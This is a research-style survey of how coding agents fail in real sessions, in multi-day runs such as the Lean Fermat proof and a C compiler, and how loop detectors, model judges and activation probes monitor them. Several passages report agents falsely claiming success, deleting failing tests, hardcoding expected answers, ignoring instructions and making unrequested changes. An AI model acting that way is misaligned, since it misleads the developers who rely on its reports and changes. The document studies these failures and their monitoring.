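| Nobody gave it a meaningful review | 228 |
| It duplicated another pull request | 142 |
| It failed automated checks | 99 |
| The project did not want the feature | 24 |
| The code was incorrect | 19 |
| The code was incomplete | 15 |
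| The agent did not follow reviewers' instructions | 9 |
| Other | 26 |

Most of these rejections are weak evidence of how well the agent codes, because nobody had assessed the unreviewed changes and the duplicates may contain good work. In one case, the project closed a pull request because a larger one already included its changes.

Only nine pull requests were rejected mainly because the agent ignored or misunderstood reviewers, whereas agents broke constraints in 38% of the session episodes. These figures are compatible because an agent cannot ignore a reviewer who never responds, and a developer may correct a broken constraint long before anyone opens a pull request. A finished pull request also does not show whether the agent reached it directly or after an hour of repeating itself.

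### What the records miss

Developers don't always complain when something goes wrong. They may fix the code by hand, click undo or close the session. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign of a problem. Many users sent only one message and so had no chance to object, but even in longer conversations the figure was 50%. The share is probably lower for coding, where a crash is hard to miss.

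Because developers don't report every failure, logs probably also overstate broken constraints relative to faulty code. Developers can easily recognise when the agent breaks a rule they wrote, and they usually have to say so. But they may fix a small coding mistake themselves, since that can be quicker than describing it.

Other faults become apparent only after the session ends. Baumann and colleagues scanned the committed code for security weaknesses and found 0.47 per 1,000 lines when agents wrote nearly all of it, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. The scanner can raise false alarms, and one kind of flaw made up a third of the findings. Still, such problems can easily go unnoticed when the developer and agent are discussing whether a feature works.

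Public logs also leave out private company projects, where agents may have to deal with old, undocumented code. The logs come from a small and unusual group of developers who chose to publish their sessions. By comparison, one sample of GitHub Copilot use that Liu, Qiu and colleagues examined in *Agentic Coding in the Wild* contained 13 million sessions from June 2026.

### Why logs and benchmarks disagree

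In *Failure as a Process*, unchecked assumptions caused about twice as many failures as ignored requirements. The order appears roughly reversed in the session logs, where broken constraints were far more common than wrong diagnoses.

Part of the difference comes from what each kind of study can detect. Benchmark tasks contain few rules about how to work, and tests usually check only the result, so an agent that asks for needless confirmation or changes unrelated files may still pass, while a developer would object. Tests can also miss problems with the result itself. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues, but none of the 15 changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. A wrong diagnosis, by contrast, may be obvious to someone reading the full run but look like ordinary faulty code to a developer who sees only that the fix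 failed.

The studies also count different things. *Failure as a Process* assigns one cause to each failed run, whereas the session study counts every breakdown, including those in sessions that ended well. The kinds of failure also depend on the task. On SWE-EVO, which has long lists of requirements, GPT-5 failed mainly by misreading or ignoring those requirements. Neither ranking is therefore a general list of what coding agents do wrong. Benchmarks are better for finding out why an agent fails when it works alone, and session logs are better for finding out what developers have to correct. Those corrections may also differ from what developers say they want in surveys.

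A fairer comparison would give different agents the same real work, but researchers cannot just resend a developer's old messages. An objection to an early commit makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to play the developer. The model works from a list of what the developer wanted and when they raised each point, and it objects only if the new agent does something that warrants an objection.

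The researchers tested this on 89 recorded sessions by telling one agent to repeat the actions the developer had objected to and another to avoid them. The agent that avoided them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. However, the score penalised extra messages from the simulated developer, so avoiding objections would raise the score even if the final code was no better. In about half of the replays, the simulated developer also asked for work that the real one never requested.

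In replays of 58 sessions with five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the best model depended on how the developer gave instructions, such as whether they supplied the details at the start or along the way. In a separate trial, 16 developers ranked three agents and then read replays of their own sessions with each one. Fourteen changed their rankings, and ten of those chose a different agent as the best.

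## Case reports of runs lasting days or weeks

Session logs mostly show short turns, so they reveal little about agents that work for days at a time. The evidence about such long runs comes from individual projects that companies and researchers have chosen to describe. The best-documented ones from 2026 are two computer-checked proofs, a compiler and a company's own codebase:

| Project | Who set the goal and plan | What checked the work | Human input during the run | Result |
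|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (11 days) | People wrote the goal; agents planned the steps | A proof checker, and agents reviewing one another | Occasional hints about priorities | Correct proof, but code that is hard to reuse |
| Finite simple groups (24 days) | Staff wrote the goal and an initial blueprint | A proof checker | Staff directed the agents | Correct proof, with repairs to the published one |
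| C compiler (two weeks) | One researcher set the goal and part of the design | Test suites and an existing compiler | The researcher kept improving the tests | Builds Linux, with known defects |
| HumanLayer's codebase (three or four months) | The company | Very little, on purpose | Light supervision | Abandoned |

### How a proof checker judges each part

Both proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from earlier results. Fermat's Last Theorem can look like this in Lean:

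```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first line introduces four natural numbers. The second requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive and *n* to be greater than 2, and the third is the claim. The proof follows.

Agents can split a large proof into parts that Lean checks separately, with a clear result for each. For example, one agent can show that theorem A follows from two smaller statements, B and C, while two others prove B and C. It is also easy to detect when an agent wrongly claims to have finished, because Lean flags anything left unproved.

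The final proof in the Fermat project uses 29,511 theorems. If agents had left an unnoticed error in one of every 100,000 theorems, the proof would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. Lean makes that risk very small.

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the statement being proved means what its author intended. If someone typed `a < 0` instead of `0 < a` as a condition on a natural number, no number would meet it, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Lean also doesn't stop an agent from spending days trying to prove a false intermediate statement. This dead end is hard to recognise because Lean rejects a failed proof in the same way whether the statement is false or just difficult. Someone therefore has to check the statements as well as the proofs.

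### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem dates from the 17th century, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean. The agents ran on an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), by the Columbia University group DAPLab. Anthropic then adopted DAPLab's platform, also called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of which statements depend on which, so an agent can look up what still needs a proof instead of remembering it. With this platform, the agents finished in 11 days, a figure that does not seem to include the failed attempts.

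People wrote only the one-line goal, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. After that they sometimes offered encouragement or commented on priorities, such as asking for one of the main theorems soon. However, the agents had a published argument to follow and adapted 106 files from mathematicians' earlier projects. They had to fill in an enormous number of missing details but did not have to discover why the theorem is true.

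Before the agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning about a case without calculating it. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before any agent had started on a proof. Two days earlier, the agents had found another false statement, corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it within three hours. Either false statement could have led to a long dead end.

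The agents were much worse at estimating difficulty. On the morning of day 5, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, but finished it that evening. An agent that trusted such an estimate could easily abandon an approach that was about to work.

Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, so Anthropic rebuilt the whole proof as one project and ran two outside checking tools on it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, also compiled the code and ran a standard checker. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he then inspected about 100 unusual lines for signs of cheating and concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

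The code is a much less impressive base for further work. When Anthropic asked Claude to compare it with human-written work, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Lean does not reject this duplication because it does not make a proof wrong. An update to Lean and its main library required changes to 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.

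A second run in November needed even less direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents using an early version of that model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They did not have Prove2Me and no researcher steered them, but the harness reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time was left. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

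But these agents started with more help. They received a one-sentence sketch of the argument, 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. Choosing good milestones is much of the planning, and human plans also helped agents greatly on LongCLI-Bench. The second run shows that agents can carry out a well-divided plan without supervision, but it is weaker evidence that they can make one.

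### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to translate a mathematical proof into Lean in 24 days. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. It proves that the list of finite simple groups is complete. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups.

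People did much more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematical work, and includes the blueprint the team gave the agents at the start. The plan had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). This is good evidence that people and agents can finish a huge project quickly together, but the agents did not work unattended.

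The published proof also contained mistakes. Most were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the team had to depart from it. In the most serious, a 1986 proof relied on a claim that has a counterexample. Agents could have tried to prove this claim forever without succeeding. Lean could reject the faulty step but could not provide a replacement. 虎嗅网 reports that the agents found the problem and that the repair, which needed a new theorem, came from working with Lyons and Solomon, two experts on the original classification.

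A team led by Tsinghua University has been formalising the same classification more slowly. From January to August 2026, its system proved four major theorems on the way to the full result, and its longest run lasted just over nine days. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes two features that should help with dead ends. The system records failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them, and it pauses and asks a person when it reaches something doubtful.

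### A compiler that builds Linux

Most software has no equivalent of Lean. Tests check only particular cases, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong elsewhere. In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tested how far agents could get under these conditions by having 16 of them write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a simple harness that started a new session with an empty context whenever an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 finished one. Agents claimed tasks by writing files to a shared folder, and when stuck they often kept a list of failed approaches. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

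Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment rather than directing the agents step by step. The "Almost" in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, because Carlini did intervene. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes. Agents left alone could also spend hours running tests, so the harness included a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them.

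The biggest intervention came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. The kernel was one huge test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them moving again with GCC, an established compiler:

1. GCC compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handles the rest.
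2. If the kernel works, the fault is not in the files that the new compiler handled.
3. If it fails, GCC takes over some of those files, and the agent tries again.

If one of 64 files is faulty and each round rules out half of the remaining files, six rounds are enough to find it. Because the files were chosen at random, different agents could also find and fix different bugs. This method misses pairs of files that fail only together, so the project needed another technique for those.

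The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most test suites. However, the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, its assembler and linker have bugs, and it cannot compile every project. The code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors must fit within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this stage, although the goal was a compiler with no dependencies.

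Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but had limited success, because changes often broke features that already worked. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used Clang compiler, was still generally impressed, according to a summary of his review in Willison (2026).

### HumanLayer's abandoned code

HumanLayer, which makes software for working with coding agents, let its own agents work with light supervision for three or four months. Its chief executive, Dex Horthy, gives this account in Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. By the end, the project had 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, with four processes that communicated in several ways, and the company abandoned it.

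This test suggests that these agents would not reliably clean up a bad design on their own. The conditions were unusually poor, so it does not show what would happen if a developer reviewed each change. Horthy thinks bad code leads to more bad code because agents imitate what they find. In a small trial on SlopCodeBench, even Claude Fable and GPT Sol passed only a third of the stages.

The experiments in which models copied their own earlier answers make this explanation plausible. But one abandoned codebase is weak evidence for it, since the agents might have made the same design mistakes without bad examples to copy.

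### Do long runs fail without anyone noticing?

Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that many reported successes are failures that nobody has noticed. An agent makes a mistake, reports success and builds on the mistake. It may also delete a failing test or write the expected answer directly into the code. Gorman cites as examples Anthropic's compiler and a web browser built by agents at Cursor, a code editor company, and asserts that neither worked.

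Gorman prefers to check tests by mutation testing, which means putting small faults into a program to see whether the tests catch them. In the duration function from earlier, someone might change the minutes in an hour from 60 to 61. If every test still passes, the tests would miss that fault. This is a good way to find out how far to trust a passing test suite, but it cannot show that the original program was wrong.

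Gorman's verdict on the compiler is too strong. The compiler largely works, since it can build a working Linux kernel, and Carlini listed its defects openly. Still, the early stage that it hands to GCC is close to what Gorman has in mind. Someone who saw only that the kernel starts correctly could easily miss that part of the goal was unmet. Carlini shares the broader concern, warning that passing tests rarely mean the job is done. Gorman's verdict on the browser is hard to assess because Gorman gives no test results for it.

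The Fermat proof is a much clearer counterexample. It came from an 11-day run with little human input, and both independent tools and an outside mathematician, Buzzard, checked the result. The claim that people intervened little is Anthropic's own, and Buzzard's check does not confirm it. One success also does not meet Gorman's standard of *reliable* autonomy, especially after several failed attempts. But those failures were noticed, and the successful run shows that errors need not build up undetected over a long run if something checks every part.

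HumanLayer's experience fits the objection better. A tangled design can pass its tests for months, and by the time the damage is obvious, repairing it may take more work than starting again. Even in the Fermat project, the checker ensured that the proof was correct but did not prevent a lot of duplicated code.

### Who reports these cases, and why

Nearly everyone who describes these projects has a commercial interest in them. Anthropic sells the models used for the Fermat proof and the compiler. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of achievements that includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but the list doesn't mention the milestones and lemmas the agents received. Axiom is a startup promoting its own proving system. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, was founded on the bet that agents should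 run for hours in the cloud.

The sceptics also have commercial interests. HumanLayer sells tools that help engineers stay in control of agents, and Gorman sells training for software developers. This doesn't make their accounts false, but it affects which projects they choose to write about.

Because companies choose which long runs to report, these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. A company that attempts ten long projects and describes only the two that worked has a success rate of 20%, but its published reports could look the same as those of a company that attempted two and succeeded at both. Outsiders can check a finished proof, but few can afford to repeat the run. The Next Web estimates that the output of the 11-day Fermat run would have cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model.

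A single success proves that a task is possible, and changes made during a project can suggest why agents had been stuck. The Next Web treats Prove2Me as the only difference between the failed and successful Fermat attempts. That probably overstates the platform's effect, because the later agents also had work from the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate. The compiler project provides clearer evidence. Its 16 agents kept fixing the same bug while the whole kernel was a single test, and they began to make separate progress once Carlini changed how the test worked.

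## How loop detectors work and what they miss

Loop detectors are meant to detect automatically when an agent is stuck, which Carlini had to do by hand in the compiler project. The simplest only count steps. Others compare actions and results, use a model to judge the run, or monitor the agent model's internal activity.

### Limits on steps, time and money

Most toolkits for building agents can limit a run's steps, time or cost. LangChain can cap the number of iterations, OpenAI's Agents SDK can cap the number of turns, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* includes cost limits in its list of controls.

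A step limit cannot distinguish a loop from slow progress. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, ran the same scenarios with limits of 20, 30 and 40 steps. Claude Opus 5 hit the 20-step limit in 0.5% of rounds, while Gemini 3.5 Flash hit it in 89.2%. Doubling the limit to 40 raised Gemini's pass rate from 3% to 13%, so the lower limit had probably cut off some runs that would have succeeded. But Gemini still hit the 40-step limit in 44.1% of rounds, and it used many of the extra steps to reread files and repeat commands.

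Reaching a limit also isn't evidence that the work is good or bad. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on harness design, lists five ways a run can end, and only the first is evidence that the work is good: the work passes an independent check, the budget runs out, a person's approval is pending, someone uses the kill switch, or the check cannot give a verdict.

### Searching for loops that have no limit

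A limit helps only if it covers the whole cycle. Suppose an agent may take 20 turns per attempt, and a second model reviews each attempt and can send it back. If nothing limits the number of reviews, the program can run forever without any attempt exceeding 20 turns.

Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-Scan, that looks for such gaps in a program's source code without running it:

1. It lists the model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and exits in the code.
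2. It connects them in a graph, including connections that a toolkit creates behind the scenes.
3. It finds cycles that an agent can enter and that repeat costly operations or keep adding to the agent's history.
4. It discards cycles that a firm limit covers. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a firm limit.
5. GPT-5.5 filters out likely false alarms, and two of the researchers review the rest.

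In a sample assistant from NVIDIA, for example, if the model's reply is empty, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and asks again. Nothing limits the number of retries, and each one makes the history longer.

The first four steps found 340 candidates in the 6,549 projects. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74, of which the researchers confirmed 68. The six false alarms had limits that the tool failed to recognise. The most common faults were missing limits on retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14).

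These figures show that the tool's reports are usually correct, but not how many faults it misses. Hou and colleagues found seven missed faults by checking extra alerts from Codex and a plain GPT-5.5 prompt, and all three methods may have missed others. The GPT-5.5 filter also made the results vary slightly, and three runs found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults. A confirmed fault means that the code permits an endless loop, not that anyone has seen one happen. The tool also cannot detect an agent that gets stuck on a task within its limits, because doing so requires watching the run.

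### The repeated-action rule

The simplest way to watch a run is to look for repeated actions. The harness turns each tool name and its arguments into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical text and almost certainly different for any other text. If *h*ₜ is the hash at step *t*, the rule flags a loop when that hash has appeared at least *k* times in the last *W* steps:

#{ *i* : *t* − *W* < *i* ≤ *t* and *h*ᵢ = *h*ₜ } ≥ *k*

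Here is the rule with *k* = 3 and *W* = 10 on an invented run:

```
step  action                           result               count
 1    run test_duration                expected 90, got 60  1
 2    run test_duration                expected 90, got 60  2
 3    run test_duration                expected 90, got 60  3  FLAG
 4    pip install freezegun            no network           1
 5    python -m pip install freezegun  no network           1
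 6    pip3 install --user freezegun    no network           1
 7    start build                      started              1
 8    check build                      210 of 640 files     1
 9    check build                      395 of 640 files     2
10    check build                      640 of 640 files     3  FLAG
```

The flag at step 3 is correct. The rule misses the failed strategy in steps 4 to 6 because each command is worded differently. The flag at step 10 is a false alarm, since the agent was only waiting for a build, which has just finished.

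*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that uses this rule with *k* = 3 and *W* = 20. At the first flag, the harness warns the model and skips the call. If the model repeats the call, the harness asks the user whether to allow it. These settings would also flag the successful six-step fix of the duration bug, in which the agent ran the same tests at steps 1, 4 and 6. The harness would skip the third test run, which shows that the fix works.

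A window of five steps would avoid this false alarm but miss slower loops. To contain *k* occurrences of an action that recurs every *p* steps, a window must span at least (*k* − 1)*p* + 1 steps. With *k* = 3, a five-step window catches an agent alternating between two actions but misses any longer cycle. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, describes runs in which the agent reopened the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps. Catching that loop would take a window of about 31 steps.

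Other detectors count streaks of identical calls. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the model after five identical calls in a row, and any different call resets the count. It would not flag the six-step fix, because the agent edited the code between tests. In OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection*, calls to other tools do not reset a tool's streak, but a change in that tool's inputs does. A call that includes the current time therefore never counts as a repeat unless the developer specifies which inputs to compare.

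False alarms also happen in real products. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a Cursor user reports that the editor cut off an answer containing an internet address in binary, which naturally has a long run of zeros. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, LyalinDotCom reports that Gemini CLI gave a loop warning during a single slow search. These are individual complaints, so they do not show how common such errors are.

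### Comparing results and file state

A detector can avoid the false alarm at step 10, where the number of compiled files kept changing, by comparing results as well as commands. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) looks for repeated commands that produce repeated failures. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes settings that warn the agent after 10 repeated calls and block them after 20 if the results are also identical. The comparison ignores details such as how long a command took, because they would make every result look new. But if the build tool printed only "still building", the results would match and the agent could still look stuck.

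The harness can also hash the project's files to detect when an agent has restored an old version of the code, even if it used a different command. But each new wrong edit to billing.py creates a new file state, so a detector that treated every new state as progress would miss that loop.

OpenClaw's main detector is off by default, and its documentation says flagship models rarely need it. A narrower check stays on and stops the run if the agent makes three identical calls with identical results after the harness has shortened an overfull history. Checking at this point makes sense because *DeLoop* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 2.9 times as often in runs where the harness had summarised the history as in runs with the full history.

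### The five patterns in OpenHands

OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes a detector that is on by default and can stop a run. It looks for five patterns, shown here with the rules in a copy of its 2025 source code:

| Pattern | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Same action, same result | Four times in a row |
| Same action, error each time | Three times in a row |
| Monologue | Three identical messages with no tool result in between |
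| Alternation | Two action-result pairs taking turns over six steps |
| Context-window errors | At least ten shortenings of the history, with two of the last ten back to back |

The documentation gives the threshold for alternation as six or more cycles, but the code checks only six steps, or three cycles.

What the detector catches also depends on how it matches steps. According to the documentation, it compares the agent's stated thought as well as its action, so an agent could run the same command many times without triggering the detector if it worded its reasoning differently each time. The 2025 code from OpenHands compares the results of shell commands only by the command and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, so four checks on a healthy build could count as a loop even if the output changed each time.

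The alternation rule is also narrow, because it looks only for cycles of two actions. If an agent repeatedly adds up all the units, runs the tests, restores the old version and runs the tests again, with each step as a separate action, the cycle has four actions and the detector never flags it.

### Does catching exact repeats help?

Runs with loops fail more often. *DeLoop* reports an average failure rate across six Qwen3 and Gemini models of 59.5% for runs with loops and 33.4% for runs without them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. But hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures.

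In another test, a blocker refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced the share of runs with a loop from 57.3% to 46.7%, but the success rate hardly changed, at 25.3% compared with 25.1%. The model still attempted a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker.

Training the model on its own loops was much better at stopping them. Afterwards, 6.1% of runs had a loop, but the success rate rose only to 25.9%, so loops in this small model seem to be mostly a symptom of failure. The same training raised the success rates of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions by about seven percentage points, so loops may do more harm in models that could otherwise solve the task. The gains may differ in real software projects because these were artificial tool-use tasks.

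### Asking another model to judge

A model judge can identify the three pip commands as the same failed strategy. But each check requires another model call, so some designs use a simple rule first. In *TokenEconomizer*, the judge is called only after a rule has flagged the run. It receives a digest with the last 24 actions, edited file names and error types, and is instructed to let the run continue if there is any sign of progress. The digest leaves out the task and file contents, so the judge can detect repeated failures but has little basis for deciding whether the approach could ever work.

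A pull request for Gemini CLI gives its judge the user's original request, tells it to examine file paths and line numbers, and makes exceptions for batch work. These changes should help the judge distinguish an agent making the same edit in 40 files from one repeating an edit 40 times in one file.

Deciding how often to check is also hard. *Cadence* (2026) tested existing monitors on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports, and found that those with a fixed schedule gave either too much guidance or too little. Its own monitor adjusts how often it checks based on how well the run seems to be going. Even a capable judge can miss most failures. The live monitor in *Failure as a Process* caught at most 28.8% of cases past lock-in.

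### Reading the model's internal activity

*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) compares a model judge with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. The study used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model with 42 layers. After every two steps, the probe takes 2,560 numbers from layer 28, averaged over the last ten tokens, and estimates the probability that the model is looping, drifting off topic or stuck. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe added no measurable delay, while the judge took up about 11% of the running time.

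The probe's training data contained only 35 examples, ten of them degraded. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on examples held out of its training, the probe scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten degraded examples are far too few for a precise estimate, and the score is probably inflated because it comes from layer 28, the best of the four layers tested. A second round of data collection found only three degraded examples in 32, too few to calculate a score. The labels also came from the judge, which was the same Gemma model, so the probe was trained to reproduce its judgments, including the mistaken ones.

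The main test ran each of six tasks three times with no monitor, three times with the judge and three times with the probe. The tasks included the liar paradox, a startup plan and the design of an algorithm, but none involved working in a code repository. Gemma graded its own answers. The probe raised the average grade by 0.47 standard deviations and the judge raised it by 0.05. Much of the probe's gain came from the liar paradox, and its average gain on the other five tasks was 0.16.

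Khan and Khan conclude that monitoring helps most on tasks prone to loops and should stay off for structured ones such as algorithm design. Their figures do not support this well. In their summary, the probe's average effect on the two structured tasks is zero, but the separate results for those tasks average 0.37. Three runs per condition are also too few to establish such a pattern.

The study therefore shows that a probe can run with little compute, but not that it can detect loops in coding agents. Developers who use Claude or GPT models through an online service also cannot attach their own probe, because they cannot access the model's internal activity.

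### Why rare loops lead to many false alarms

Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms when loops are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs loop, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy runs. It flags 40 looping runs and 19 healthy ones, so about a third of its flags are false alarms.

Now suppose it checks each healthy run ten times, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each check. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, which means about 174 false flags:

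| Checks per healthy run | True flags | False flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 10 | 40 | 174 | 19% |

Extra checks might also catch more loops, but even if the detector caught all 50, only 22% of its flags would be correct. Real checks are not fully independent, because they read much of the same record, so the number of false flags would probably lie between the two figures. Keeping false flags at 19 with ten independent checks would require lowering each check's false alarm rate to about 0.2%.

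The Gemini CLI pull request makes the judge check for loops less often. The first check moves from turn 30 to turn 40, and the default gap between checks grows from three turns to ten. At those default gaps, a 100-turn run would have about seven checks instead of 24.

A weak monitor can look accurate when most runs fail. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that compares an agent's actions with patterns learned from earlier runs. On SWE-agent runs, 85.9% of its flags were correct and it caught 95.5% of failures. But about 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise and caught every failure. At a much stricter setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. That setting would be more useful for interrupting agents automatically, although the result may not hold on new runs.

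### Why a dead end is harder to spot

A detector can find repetition just by comparing a step with earlier ones, but recognising a dead end requires determining whether any continuation of the current approach could reach the goal, which depends on the task, the code and the tools.

*CURA* tested a more elaborate repetition rule on 15 long runs that had also been reviewed by hand, and its results matched the manual review on 12. The rule flagged runs in which sequences of three actions kept recurring and few new actions appeared. It wrongly flagged an agent that was formatting table cells one at a time, which is repetitive but useful. It also missed agents that kept switching between different wrong approaches, because no sequence repeated. *CURA* concludes that a practical detector needs a measure of progress, such as completed milestones or changes to files.

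A measure of progress would help with the duration bug, because the test result stays at 60 while the agent keeps editing billing.py. It would not reveal the dead end with the replacement library, where more tests passed after each edit but the last test could never pass.

Loops may also be a small share of failures. Of 71 failed runs in *CURA*, six reached the step limit, and four of those six were loops. Agents claimed to have finished 331 times, and 64 of those claims were wrong. A loop detector would not catch an agent that goes straight to the wrong result and stops.

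The restart experiments by Shen and colleagues came closer to measuring dead ends directly. But this method can take dozens of extra runs for each point, and it works only if there is a reliable test for success.

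## Trials of automatic correction during a run

The simplest way to correct an agent after a monitor flags a loop is to have a second model read the run, identify what is wrong and add advice to the agent's context. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on the everyday work of Meta's engineers, using a system of the same name.

### How Wink works and how often agents need it

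At fixed intervals, such as every five steps, Wink's second model looks for loops, ignored instructions, unrequested changes and repeated tool-call failures. If it finds one of these problems, it writes the agent a short list of dos and don'ts that the developer never sees. For example, it advises an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file to use the contents already in its history. The agent keeps working during each check, so the advice can arrive late.

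Nanda and colleagues first measured how common these problems were in 42,920 runs sampled over five weeks, before Wink intervened:

| Problem | All sampled runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 15.95% | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Tool-call failures | 14.02% | 10.99% | 11.08% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% | 6.55% | 5.20% |
| Loops | 5.21% | 2.18% | 3.59% |
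| At least one of these | 29.2% | | |

They define a loop broadly, as three or more similar tool calls in a row, repeated edits to one file, or long reasoning that leads nowhere. A model judge applied the labels, and the researchers required at least 80% of its flags to be correct, so up to a fifth of the flagged loops may be false alarms.

Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but looped more often, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers may have given Opus harder tasks, so this does not show that it would loop more than Sonnet on the same work.

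### Wink's recovery rate and its controlled results

A model judge read the 15 steps after each piece of advice from Wink and counted the agent as recovered if it had stopped the flagged behaviour and made clear progress. The recovery rate was 90.93% in the 5,194 runs where Wink intervened once and 79.07% in the 5,360 runs where it intervened several times.

Counting only runs with one intervention favors successful runs, because an agent that keeps looping will usually get a second intervention and drop out of the count. This matters most for loops, because about 71% of runs with reasoning problems, the category that contains loops, needed more than one intervention, compared with 37% of runs with tool-call failures.

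Neither recovery rate can be compared with a rate for agents that received no intervention. Suppose 80 of 100 looping agents would have stopped looping within 15 steps anyway, and advice helped five more do so. The recovery rate would be 85%, but the advice would have helped only 5% of the agents. Nanda and colleagues saw agents recover before late advice reached them.

Two experiments had a control group. In the first, Wink checked 1,470 runs but gave advice in only about half of them. The second was a 15-day test that switched Wink on for half of Meta's live traffic:

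| Measure | Without advice | With advice | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that found misbehaviour (first test) | 18.61% | 15.14% | −18.6% |
| Tool calls that failed | 5.29% | 5.07% | −4.2% |
| Engineer interventions per session | | | −4.2% |
| Tokens per session | | | −5.3% |
| Running time per session | | | −4.3% (could be chance) |

The first result is probably real, but the reported significance test overstates its certainty. The test treats every check as independent, although each run had more than five checks of largely the same record. The detector that triggered the advice also produced the score, and it may have kept flagging an old mistake in runs where no advice followed.

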